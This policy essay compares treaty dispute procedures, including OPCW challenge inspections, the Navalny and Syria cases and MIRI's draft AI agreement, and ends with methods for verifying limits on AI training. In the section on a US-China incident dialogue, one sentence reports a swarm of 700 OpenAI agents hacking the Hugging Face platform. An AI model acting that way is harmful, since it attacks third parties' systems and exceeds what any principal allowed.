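The OPCW might have trouble keeping to the timetable. By 31 May 2025, 51 members had not designated any point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies that a team could use, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Another 20 had sent either no visa information or none that applied to inspectors. Flights could also be a problem. In an exercise for a 2002 expert workshop, described by Tucker (2002) in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the imaginary inspection needed 30 people, but the two airlines that flew to the country had room for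 only ten on each flight.

### Managed access

Governments would not have agreed to inspections "anywhere" if inspectors could look at everything they found there. The convention therefore provides for managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion. The host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so that the results don't reveal a company's recipe. It can also have the inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random, or, in exceptional cases, let only one inspector into a sensitive area.

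In return, the host has to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is innocent. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach. If it allows less than full access, it must offer some other way to answer the concern.

The two sides can argue over what counts as "every reasonable effort," and the 84 hours keep running while they do. But even if the inspectors can't settle the matter, they can report how much the host cooperated, so there will at least be a record if a state covers every machine and explains nothing. The Standing Consultative Commission had no equivalent.

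Several countries, including the United States, India and Pakistan, had held practice inspections by 2002. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that, in Britain's own practice inspections, no building had been so sensitive that the host could not provide some form of access, though access needed careful preparation. He added that hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. Tucker cautioned that these exercises had used teams of only about ten, far fewer than a large military or industrial site might need.

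For AI, the difficulty is that logging off the computers would shut down the very thing that the inspectors had come to see.

### The vote to stop an inspection

The Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. This takes the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and nine of them can let the inspection go ahead by staying away. The Council goes on discussing the case during the inspection, but this must not delay the team.

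Snapback in the Iran deal later used the same basic idea, but a mistake does less harm in the chemical case. An innocent state has to put up with an unwelcome inspection for a few days, whereas an innocent Iran could have lost its sanctions relief.

The convention also gives the accused some protection after an inspection. The Council reviews the final report and considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to demand an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. A two-member AI commission could not copy this system exactly, because disqualifying both the accuser and the accused would leave nobody to vote.

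### Why nobody has asked for one

In its July 2025 update, the OPCW told the Executive Council that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. It also said that no member had requested an investigation of alleged use, a related procedure for when someone may have used chemical weapons.

By 2002, as Tucker noted, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of doing so at its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser had requested an inspection. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (Naidu Gade, 2013), written by a former chief weapons inspector at the OPCW, attributed the lack of requests to mutual confidence and trust between the members. The earlier accusations made that explanation hard to believe even in 2013.

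One likelier reason is that accusers fear finding nothing. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun", such as filled munitions, and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies that pointed to a violation. The accused state would call the lack of a smoking gun an acquittal, even if it had removed the evidence before the inspectors arrived. An accuser avoids that risk if it keeps its suspicions private or only repeats them in speeches.

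Another reason not to request a challenge inspection is that the request can expose intelligence. It has to give a location and the grounds for suspicion, and it goes to a council of 41 governments that may include the accused state and its friends. The American delegates in Geneva worried about what they revealed to one rival in a closed room, and a challenge request would reveal information to dozens of governments. This can't explain every case, though. The United States, France and Britain bombed three Syrian sites in April 2018, so they were willing to reveal which places they suspected.

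Governments may also worry about retaliation in kind. A state that demands to see a rival's chemical plant can expect the rival to demand to see one of its military bases a few weeks later. Tucker listed this risk among the considerations that would affect when and where the first inspection took place. The risk would matter a great deal between the United States and China, because each has AI laboratories and military computing centres that it would hate to show the other.

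Finally, governments have found less confrontational ways to involve the OPCW. The OPCW says it has carried out special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, all without a challenge request. For instance, after somebody attacked a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples there, which did not require Russia's permission.

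This last explanation is probably the strongest for cases of chemical weapons use, because the victim's country usually controls much of the evidence. It would not apply well to an AI pause, because secret training leaves no victims or samples on the accuser's territory, so most of the evidence would be in the accused state's data centres.

### American allegations against Iran

The American allegations against Iran are the clearest example of a complaint that suited a challenge inspection but never led to one. The accusations were already several years old in January 2002, when John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve compliance concerns. He rejected some members' view that requesting one was an abuse of political power.

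The United States still did not request an inspection. In November 2018 its ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, told the members that Iran had failed to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs and was still trying to obtain banned munitions, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018). A bomb-filling plant is a fixed place with distinctive equipment, so inspectors would have had something specific to look for.

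The United States may have lacked a precise location, or doubted that the plant still existed. It may also have found an unresolved accusation more useful than an answer. Iran could have tried to clear itself by asking the Council for help under Article IX, but a state can't easily prove that it has no hidden plant.

### Questions to Russia

Russia's opponents have used the clarification procedures several times. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk, in Siberia. Doctors in Berlin treated him, and laboratories identified the poison as a nerve agent of the Novichok group, which Soviet scientists had developed.

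Russia made the first 10-day demand in the Navalny case. On 23 September 2020 it asked Germany under Article IX for its test results and biological samples, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. Russia and the OPCW also discussed a visit by experts, but Russia would not accept the terms the OPCW proposed.

On 5 October 2021, 45 members put four questions to Russia, including one about the failed visit. Russia replied two days later with its own questions and more than 230 pages, mostly old correspondence, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. Germany, Britain, France and Sweden answered Russia's questions within two weeks, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021), but France turned down a Russian request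 for help with an investigation. The United Kingdom (2021) complained that Russia had not tried to answer the four questions. In April 2022 the European Union (2022) was still asking for substantive replies.

Navalny died in an Arctic prison colony in February 2024. Two years later, the *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026), published by the German Federal Foreign Office, reported that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. Russia called the claim absurd and argued that epibatidine fell outside the convention, according to the Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*. That was a poor argument, because the convention bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, whether or not it is on the lists for routine monitoring.

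This time the five governments went through the Council. The documents give the dates:

- On 5 March 2026 they submitted their clarification request, and the OPCW sent Russia a note about it the same day.
- On 13 March Russia replied, two days inside the limit, as OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) records.
- On 4 May France sent the Council a further letter, which is the subject of OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). This was exactly 60 days after the request, when the five could seek a special session of all the members without having to plead urgency.

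The accusers had given their verdict without waiting for the reply. On 11 March Germany's deputy representative told the Council that Russia had poisoned Navalny twice (Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). The United States had done something similar over the radar parts at Gomel. The five governments had laboratory results and had seen years of Russian evasion, so their confidence was understandable, but it gave Russia an easy response. At the Council's July session, the Russian representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, said his country gave every clarification on time. He said it was practically impossible to have a professional discussion with delegations that wanted a confession instead of an explanation, as the news agency RIA Novosti reported.

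Tarabrin had a point about the timing, since Russia met the deadlines in 2021 and in March 2026, but its critics still considered their questions unanswered. A clarification request can force a quick reply but can't ensure that the reply is useful. An AI agreement might get better results if it listed the records a reply must contain, such as power readings and job logs, because anyone could then see whether the accused had supplied them.

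Allegations about the war in Ukraine followed a similar course. By July 2024 the United Kingdom (2024) and 12 other members had asked the Council more than once to help clarify reports that Russian forces were using banned chemicals. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the Council for an investigation. Dutch military intelligence had tied at least three deaths to chemical weapons, and more than 2,500 people had reported symptoms, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. By March 2026 the OPCW's staff had promised technical help for Ukraine's own efforts to identify those responsible, a promise Britain welcomed in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

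The members have imposed a mild political penalty by keeping Russia off the Council. In November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes, and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) considers such responses far too weak and says Russia has faced no meaningful penalties through the OPCW.

### Investigations in Syria

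Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared its chemical weapons for destruction. Reports of further attacks soon followed. The members relied on a series of special bodies instead of requesting a challenge inspection. An OPCW fact-finding mission looked into whether attacks had taken place. From 2015 a joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations tried to identify those responsible, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give that task to the OPCW itself.

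By early 2024 these bodies had attributed nine attacks to the Syrian government and four to the Islamic State group, according to the UK government (2024). The OPCW (2026) also lists a January 2026 report against the former government's forces. In April 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote, a penalty they could impose without Russia's consent.

But the investigators could not find everything in more than ten years of work under President Assad's government. The OPCW has consistently reported that Syria's original declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. After Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate. Fact-finding work inside Syria resumed in November 2025, according to a separate report by the OPCW (2026). In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).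 On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026).

Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of bombing Syria. One target of the bombing was the Barzah research centre near Damascus, which OPCW inspectors had visited twice in 2017 without seeing anything that broke the rules. Greengarden points out that Syria knew about the first visit more than five weeks ahead. The OPCW gave notice on 19 January 2017, Syria asked for a postponement because of security concerns, and the team did not get in until 25 February.

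Twelve hours' notice would have made it much harder to clear the building. But the Syrian government would still have controlled the roads and could have cited security again, so a challenge inspection might well have met the same delay. The inspection would at least have produced an official finding that Syria had obstructed the inspectors. Most of the reported attacks involved chlorine, which has many lawful uses, so finding a stock of it would have proved little unless inspectors could link it to an attack.

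### Missed destruction deadlines

Members with declared chemical weapons had until April 2007 to destroy them, or until April 2012 with the longest possible extension. The United States, Russia and Libya missed the final date. Other members could tell without requesting an inspection, because the three had reported their progress and OPCW inspectors had watched the destruction.

The members negotiated a solution outside Article IX. In December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let destruction continue under closer supervision. The three states had to set new completion dates, report regularly and receive visits from Council delegates. The decision did not declare any state in breach. Russia finished in 2017, and all declared stockpiles had been destroyed once the United States finished in 2023.

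Iran could reasonably complain that the two largest possessors had been treated leniently. The arrangement still worked, because the states that missed the deadline admitted it and wanted to finish destroying their weapons. The Soviet Union made a similar admission about old missile launchers in 1976, when both sides could count what remained.

### Does an unused right still deter?

Supporters of challenge inspections say the right to request one can prevent violations even if nobody uses it. A government thinking of building a secret nerve-agent plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive at 12 hours' notice, and if that deters it, nobody will have a reason to send them. Bolton called the inspections a deterrent as well as a way of finding facts. The OPCW still trains its staff for them, and under the rules a request would go forward as automatically now as in 1997.

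The opposing argument is that states considering cheating can see how their accusers behave. As early as 2002, Tucker reported that some officials and analysts worried the inspections would lose all political credibility unless a state used them soon.

To catch a cheat through inspection on demand, somebody has to suspect it and request an inspection, and the inspectors then have to find the evidence. If the chances of these three steps are 60%, 90% and 50%, the cheat faces a 27% risk of exposure, which might well be enough to deter it. If the chance of a request drops to 5%, the risk falls to 1.5%. Better training for inspectors can't make up for that, because even if they always found the evidence, the risk would only be 3%.

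The lack of requests doesn't settle the argument, because there could have been none whether or not the right to request an inspection deterred anyone. The cases in which governments suspected a breach are more informative. Some are weak evidence against the inspections, which are much better suited to hidden factories and stockpiles than to a few grams of poison or a cylinder of chlorine. But the United States alleged that there was a bomb-filling plant in Iran, which is the sort of site inspectors could have checked. And when Russia refused the OPCW's terms for a visit over Navalny, a credible threat of a challenge inspection should have given the organisation more leverage, but if anyone made such a threat, it did not work.

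Disuse seems to have removed most of the deterrent, though a first successful inspection could restore much of it. The longer governments wait, the more dramatic that first request becomes, which gives them another reason to put it off.

An AI agreement could try to avoid this problem by making inspections routine from the start. Each side might have a fixed number of short-notice visits a year, as under New START, which it could use without making an accusation. The visiting state would not have to reveal its intelligence, and nobody would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Retaliation would also matter less, because both sides would expect visits anyway. For urgent cases, each side could have a separate right to demand a visit over a specific suspicion. Such a demand would seem less hostile if inspectors had already visited the country several times that year.

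## Dispute procedures written for AI agreements

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would limit AI training, and some of the drafts include a procedure for complaints. No government has adopted any of these drafts. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group. MIRI expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft and a long commentary.

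The agreement would halt large-scale training until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. It would start with the United States and China, the first two members of an Executive Council. A technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would track AI chips, monitor permitted training and coordinate inspections. In a dispute, the council would act as a compliance commission, and the technical body would do much of an inspectorate's work.

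### Five days to explain

Article XI of the agreement covers possible breaches and also "ambiguous situations", as the ABM Treaty did. Together with the inspection rules in Article X, it gives a complaint the following course:

1. The accuser tells the accused state what worries it, and informs the council and the head of the technical body.
2. The accused acknowledges this within 36 hours and provides a clarification within five days.
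3. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can ask the council to help settle the matter. The council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
4. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection, which the council must approve by consensus.
5. Once the council calls for the inspection, the accused has 24 hours to open the site.

Much of this procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues cut the convention's ten-day limit for a reply to five because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. The text doesn't make clear whether the five days run from the complaint or the acknowledgement. If they run from the acknowledgement, the wait could reach six and a half days.

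The draft also has no rule about what a clarification must contain, so a one-line denial would arguably be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have such a rule, and Russia's critics still considered their questions unanswered.

The council has no deadline for deciding after the accused replies, which is a bigger gap. The accused could answer on the fifth day, then ask for more documents and another technical session, and the accuser could not force a decision. The Iran deal at least had a time limit for each stage.

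### The inspection rules

The agreement allows officials to watch a suspected site during the 24 hours before access, and to inspect any people or vehicles that leave. This is stricter than the chemical convention, which does not let inspectors search people on foot, and could let officials find a hard drive in somebody's bag. Watching the site depends on another party's officials reaching it within hours. They might already be at a declared data centre, since the agreement gives inspectors continuing access to the chips, but a secret site could be far from the nearest inspector.

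Both the accused and the accuser must approve the inspection team. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, which would help, but the draft has no rule for what happens if the two governments reject each other's candidates. It also sets no time limit for the visit or the report.

Inspectors could make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. New START allowed a similar number, 18 a year, but its inspections did not require an accusation or anyone's approval.

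Scher and colleagues present their inspections as modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The main difference is that an inspection under the convention goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, while under their text the council must first approve it. With two members, that means the accused has to agree.

### Remedies

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, tighten restrictions on the offender's AI activities, or make the offender give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Monitoring, restrictions and loss of hardware are limited penalties of a kind the Iran deal did not spell out. An offender could lose one cluster, for example, without the whole agreement collapsing. The draft does not match remedies to breaches, so the members would have to negotiate that during a dispute.

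Protective Actions are much more drastic. They include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Article XII lets a party take them when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The party does not need the council's prior approval. It is supposed to use force only as a last resort, after trying measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it can skip these in an emergency.

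The listed measures do not include a complaint under Article XI. Article I presents the dispute procedure as a way to avoid unnecessary Protective Actions, but Article XII does not require anyone to use it.

This matters more because, under the definitions, the other parties are to assume that a state which breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The disagreement in the earlier example, over whether two training runs counted as one, could therefore become a possible ground for attack. Any attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would also be the first to judge whether it was.

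A party that takes a Protective Action must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The council then reviews the action. The attacked state can also file a complaint, which must be acknowledged within 36 hours, but it has promised not to retaliate against any "measured" action. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

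Scher and colleagues reply that states would consider such attacks whatever the text said, and that similar agreements often leave the threat unstated. They consider deterrence the core of the agreement, and argue that an explicit article makes the threat clearer and lets the parties limit it. An accused government that feared an attack would have a strong reason to answer a complaint quickly, but it might also take any complaint as a sign that an attack was coming and start hiding or defending its chips.

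### Whether the accuser has to wait

Unlike a reciprocal AI pause, the MIRI agreement has no trigger for resuming training. If China broke the limits, the United States could try to stop the Chinese project, but it would still have to observe the limits itself. It could leave only by giving 12 months' notice and cooperating with steps to ensure it could no longer build superintelligence.

The draft's limits on training are stronger than a standstill because they bind both sides before, during and after a complaint, but the draft includes no standstill on the use of force.

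This arrangement makes sense if, as its drafters believe, superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who built it, because a second state that resumed training would only add to the danger. But a government that feared losing the race more than it feared the technology would be unlikely to accept it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may end up weighing the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

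According to the commentary on Article XI, the deadlines are set in hours and days in the hope that parties will hold off on Protective Actions until the council has ruled. The commentary acknowledges, however, that no agreement can prevent a party from taking action it considers necessary for its own security.

The same is true of every treaty between powerful states, but the draft could give states more reason to wait. It could require a state to file a complaint before using force, except where a delay would clearly let the suspected project succeed. It could also require the accused to leave the suspected chips idle while the council considered the case. Otherwise the accuser has to trust a council that has no deadline, while the training may be continuing.

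The accuser would be in a better position at declared data centres. Training runs too small to be banned but above a lower monitoring threshold cannot start until both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve them in writing. The technical body can order a run to pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, though either government can veto its decisions. MIRI's *Summary*, an abbreviated account of the agreement from May 2026, says that a facility must shut down if inspectors can't verify what its chips are doing. None of these steps requires proof of a breach, but they would be of little use against a hidden site, where the accuser would need the accused government's consent even to look.

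### Evidence that would reach the accused

An accuser would normally want to give its evidence to the technical body, whose staff could check it against their own records. The draft includes a promise to protect any secrets that governments hand over. According to its commentary, the arrangements must convince intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal.

Another part of Article X seems to undo this promise. The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. If Washington handed over intelligence about a Chinese data centre, the technical body would have to pass it to Beijing. In the Standing Consultative Commission, American officials could decide what to reveal to the Soviets. Under this draft, they could keep evidence from Beijing only by withholding it from the technical body too.

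Whistleblowers would face a similar problem. A Chinese engineer could report a secret cluster anonymously, and the draft forbids officials from disclosing the engineer's identity unless strictly necessary. But details in the report might identify the engineer, and the clause on sharing makes no exception for such details.

The commentary on another article mentions a possible solution, the common intelligence-agency rule that nobody may pass on shared information without the supplier's permission. The parties could apply that rule to evidence in a complaint. But the accused would then have to answer a charge without seeing all the evidence for it, and might fairly object to any finding that relied on the hidden part.

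### The version published with the book

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its Articles XI and XII are nearly identical to those in the November 2025 text, with the same deadlines, remedies and Protective Actions. The main difference is who applies them. The book version creates an International Superintelligence Agency, with a council made up much like the UN Security Council.

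| | Version published with the book | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | At first, only the United States and China |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | By majority | By consensus |
| Change to the limit of 20 inspections a year | By majority | By consensus |
| Inspectors | The agency's own officials, if accuser and accused approve them | Any inspectors whom accuser and accused approve |
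| Information about declared training runs | The agency shares it only if it finds a violation | The United States and China receive all of it |

Under the book version, eight of the 15 members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site even if that country's government objected. The accused country could still reject the proposed inspectors, because both texts have the same rule on approving the team.

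An accused member could also try to prevent a vote. The council needs ten members present, so the accused member and five friendly states could block a decision by staying away. Under the chemical convention, a boycott would instead help the inspection go ahead.

The majority rule does not prevent delay either. Under the book version, the council has 24 hours to seek a consensus on technical changes, such as a new training threshold, and then votes. The drafters could easily have improved the procedure by extending that rule to complaints, but they did not.

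The two versions also give an accuser different evidence to start with. In the November text, the American government would see the monitoring data from Chinese facilities and could base a complaint on it. In the book version, it would see that data only if the agency had already found a violation, so it would have to rely mainly on its own intelligence. Companies might prefer the book version because it would keep their training records away from a rival government, but then only the agency could notice anything suspicious in them.

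Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council by arguing that any AI agreement depends on the United States and China, and that fewer members can change the rules more quickly. The second argument works for changes both governments want, but not for a complaint, which one of them will usually want to resist. Still, the book version would let a majority of other governments decide whether inspectors entered an American laboratory, which is hard to imagine for now given the Trump administration's stated hostility to global AI rules.

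The summary from May 2026 describes the same procedure as the November text, with a council that acts by unanimous consensus and five days to respond to an inquiry, but makes it sound more impartial than it is. MIRI calls the council a possible "neutral arbitrator" and the inspections neutral. The council could be neutral in some disputes, such as one between two smaller countries that had joined later, but in a dispute between the United States and China, its only members would be the two parties.

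### Objections to the MIRI drafts

MIRI says a common objection to such proposals is that governments lack the political will to adopt them. It replies that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that an alarming near miss or public pressure could change minds quickly. That may be right about getting an agreement signed, but it has little bearing on how disputes under the agreement would go. Two governments frightened enough to sign could still disagree about whether a particular data centre was breaking the rules.

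Another objection is that the agreement leaves too many chips in existence. A state that decided to cheat could use them immediately, leaving the others little time to react. If the parties destroyed their chips and chip factories, a cheat might need a decade to rebuild. Scher and colleagues answer that they wanted to preserve safe uses of AI, and that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would probably be enough. This answer depends heavily on the dispute procedure, which would have to turn a sign of cheating into a joint decision while the other states still had time to react.

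*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* warns that its authors are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that many of its numbers are only best guesses. The parties could test some of these numbers before relying on them. MIRI's suggested path to an agreement begins with limited information sharing and moves on to secure communication channels, notice of major training runs and joint trials of verification methods. Those trials could easily include a mock complaint to test whether a ministry can give a useful answer in five days.

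### A treaty for a global compute cap

An older draft treaty that would cap training compute globally deals with disputes in one sentence. It requires the states concerned to consult each other and seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, in line with Article 33 of the UN Charter. That article lists the usual options, including mediation, arbitration and courts.

A state that suspected a breach could ask for talks, but the draft sets no deadline and creates no commission, so the accused could let them continue indefinitely. The draft would give leaders a hotline for AI threats and commit the parties to reporting suspected non-compliance. But inspections by independent evaluators and an agency to enforce the treaty would depend on later negotiations. States would also have to report suspected dangerous projects by individuals or groups to the UN Security Council,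 where the United States and China could each veto any action.

The draft's wording would make some complaints hard to settle even if both sides acted in good faith. For example, parties must declare "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but the draft does not define the phrase. If one state found an undeclared cluster of 5,000 chips, the other could reply that it did not consider this large.

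A commission would still benefit from the requirement that each state develop emergency plans and test them regularly, to show that it could quickly detect and stop a dangerous training run. An order to halt a suspected run is more useful if the accused government has already practised carrying one out. The accuser would also be less likely to believe an excuse that stopping would take weeks.

### A dialogue about risks and incidents

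In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a forum that Washington and Beijing could set up without limiting anyone's training. The two governments would use it to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information, and establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents. They would also hold consultations and reviews there after incidents, and these are the functions most relevant to complaints.

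Such a review could cover an incident like the one in July 2026, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese company, Chinese officials could use the forum to ask how it had happened and what would prevent another attack. Both governments would already know that something had gone wrong. With a secret training run, however, the accuser may have only a suspicion, and the accused will probably deny that there was an incident.

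The two governments could define "incident" to include a suspected breach of a pause, but that might damage the forum. Godek and Elmgren argue that US–China dialogues last when they are regular, narrow in scope and valuable to both sides. Accusations of cheating would widen the scope and give the accused government a reason to stay away.

The proposed forum is modeled on the 1998 maritime agreement, whose record only partly supports the proposal. Like the maritime talks, the forum could lapse whenever relations soured unless the governments protected its meetings.

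The proposal improves on the maritime talks by giving technical officials and company representatives seats in its subgroups. Companies run most of the relevant data centres and keep the records, so their engineers could often answer questions on which a diplomat would have to wait for instructions. In September 2026 Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, identified the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the American plan for an AI notification system (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He also questioned whether the two sides would use the system effectively. His doubt has some basis, since American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

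Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that such a system requires the two governments to recognise shared vulnerabilities, which is easier than first establishing strategic trust. He thought named contacts and agreed emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. This is a good argument for a system that deals with accidents, because both sides would want to know the facts, but it is less convincing for complaints about cheating, where one side may want to hide them.

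### Promises that someone can check

Other recent work covers the stage before a dispute, when one state is trying to find out what the other is doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements but stops at the detection of a violation. Its stated limitations include not specifying what response should follow or what would make that response a deterrent. It also does not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

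*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how governments can turn broad AI safety goals into concrete claims that others can check. It discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the United States and China could develop tools that both would trust. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

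The paper is about verification. Its proposals would not by themselves give an accuser a hearing, but they could make one more productive. If a government had promised only to "refrain from dangerous training", its delegates could argue for months about what that meant. If it had instead declared that a named cluster would run only existing models, the accuser could say which part of the declaration it doubted, and the commission could ask for the records that would confirm or refute it. Joint research might also make the result harder to dismiss, because neither government could easily reject a test that its own experts had helped design.

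## What evidence a commission could test in an AI complaint

A commission hearing an AI complaint would have to find out what a group of chips had been doing, possibly weeks earlier, in a building that the accused state controlled. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Inspectors could visit a data centre and interview its staff today, but most of the technical checks that would show what the chips had been doing are still at the research stage.

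### Why training is harder to check than a radar

In the SA-5 dispute, the United States could tell that the radar was operating, and the argument was about its purpose. In an AI complaint, the accuser might not know whether the suspected work was happening at all, because an operator could switch the same chips from permitted to forbidden work without any change that satellites could detect.

An AI model is also easy to hide, unlike a large radar, which is fixed in place. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it would fit on a single drive.

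The best evidence would be job logs, training code and data, but these also contain methods that a company hides from its competitors. At a military site, they might show what the armed forces use AI for. The openness that would demonstrate compliance may also make a state less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. So an innocent government could have good reasons to withhold the records that would clear it.

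### What the accuser could bring

State A would probably start with satellite pictures, reports of chip purchases and estimates of a site's electricity use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre, and energy figures can give a rough estimate of FLOP. But AI training can't be distinguished from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling, by power use alone, so the commission would learn only how much training the site could have done.

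Someone who worked at the site could say what the chips had been used for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Intercepted messages could be just as revealing, but State A might not want to admit that it had them.

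Whatever its source, the complaint would need to name a site, some dates and a suspected activity, because State B could produce one cluster's records for March but could not refute a claim that it was training a model somewhere.

### What the accused could show

State B would probably reply with its own records, such as chip inventories, power readings and job logs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. The records would be more persuasive if they covered everything the chips had done and State B could not have altered them after the complaint.

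Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the first of these as compute accounting. The operator lists the chip-hours each job used (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), lets others check the list, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so State B would have to account for about 68% of them to rule out such a run. If State B could hide only 5% of the cluster's work, a forbidden run would take about 19 months. But 20 such clusters, each hiding 5%, could finish it in 29 days if engineers could link them efficiently. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume they can, so the accounts would have to cover small data centres as well as large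 ones.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to detect altered records by capturing all traffic into and out of a data centre and storing a time-stamped hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from data that stops matching if anyone changes the data. It does not reveal the contents, so State A could hold a copy of the hash. If State A later complained, State B would have to show that its declared work matched the stored hashes. This would make it much harder for State B to invent an innocent log later, but the method does not cover clusters that State B has never declared.

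### What a joint technical panel could check

The two governments might give the testing to a joint panel of engineers, which would report facts to the commission and leave the delegates to interpret the agreement. Asia Society found that neither government has a body clearly in charge of evaluating frontier AI, so it is not obvious whom they would appoint.

The panel would do better to build and test its tools before the first complaint. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that verification methods may be particularly suitable for joint research. It cites the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear tests.

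**Facility visits.** Inspectors could count the chips, compare them with the inventory and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately if they granted access. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. A count would reveal missing or undeclared chips, but not what the chips had been computing.

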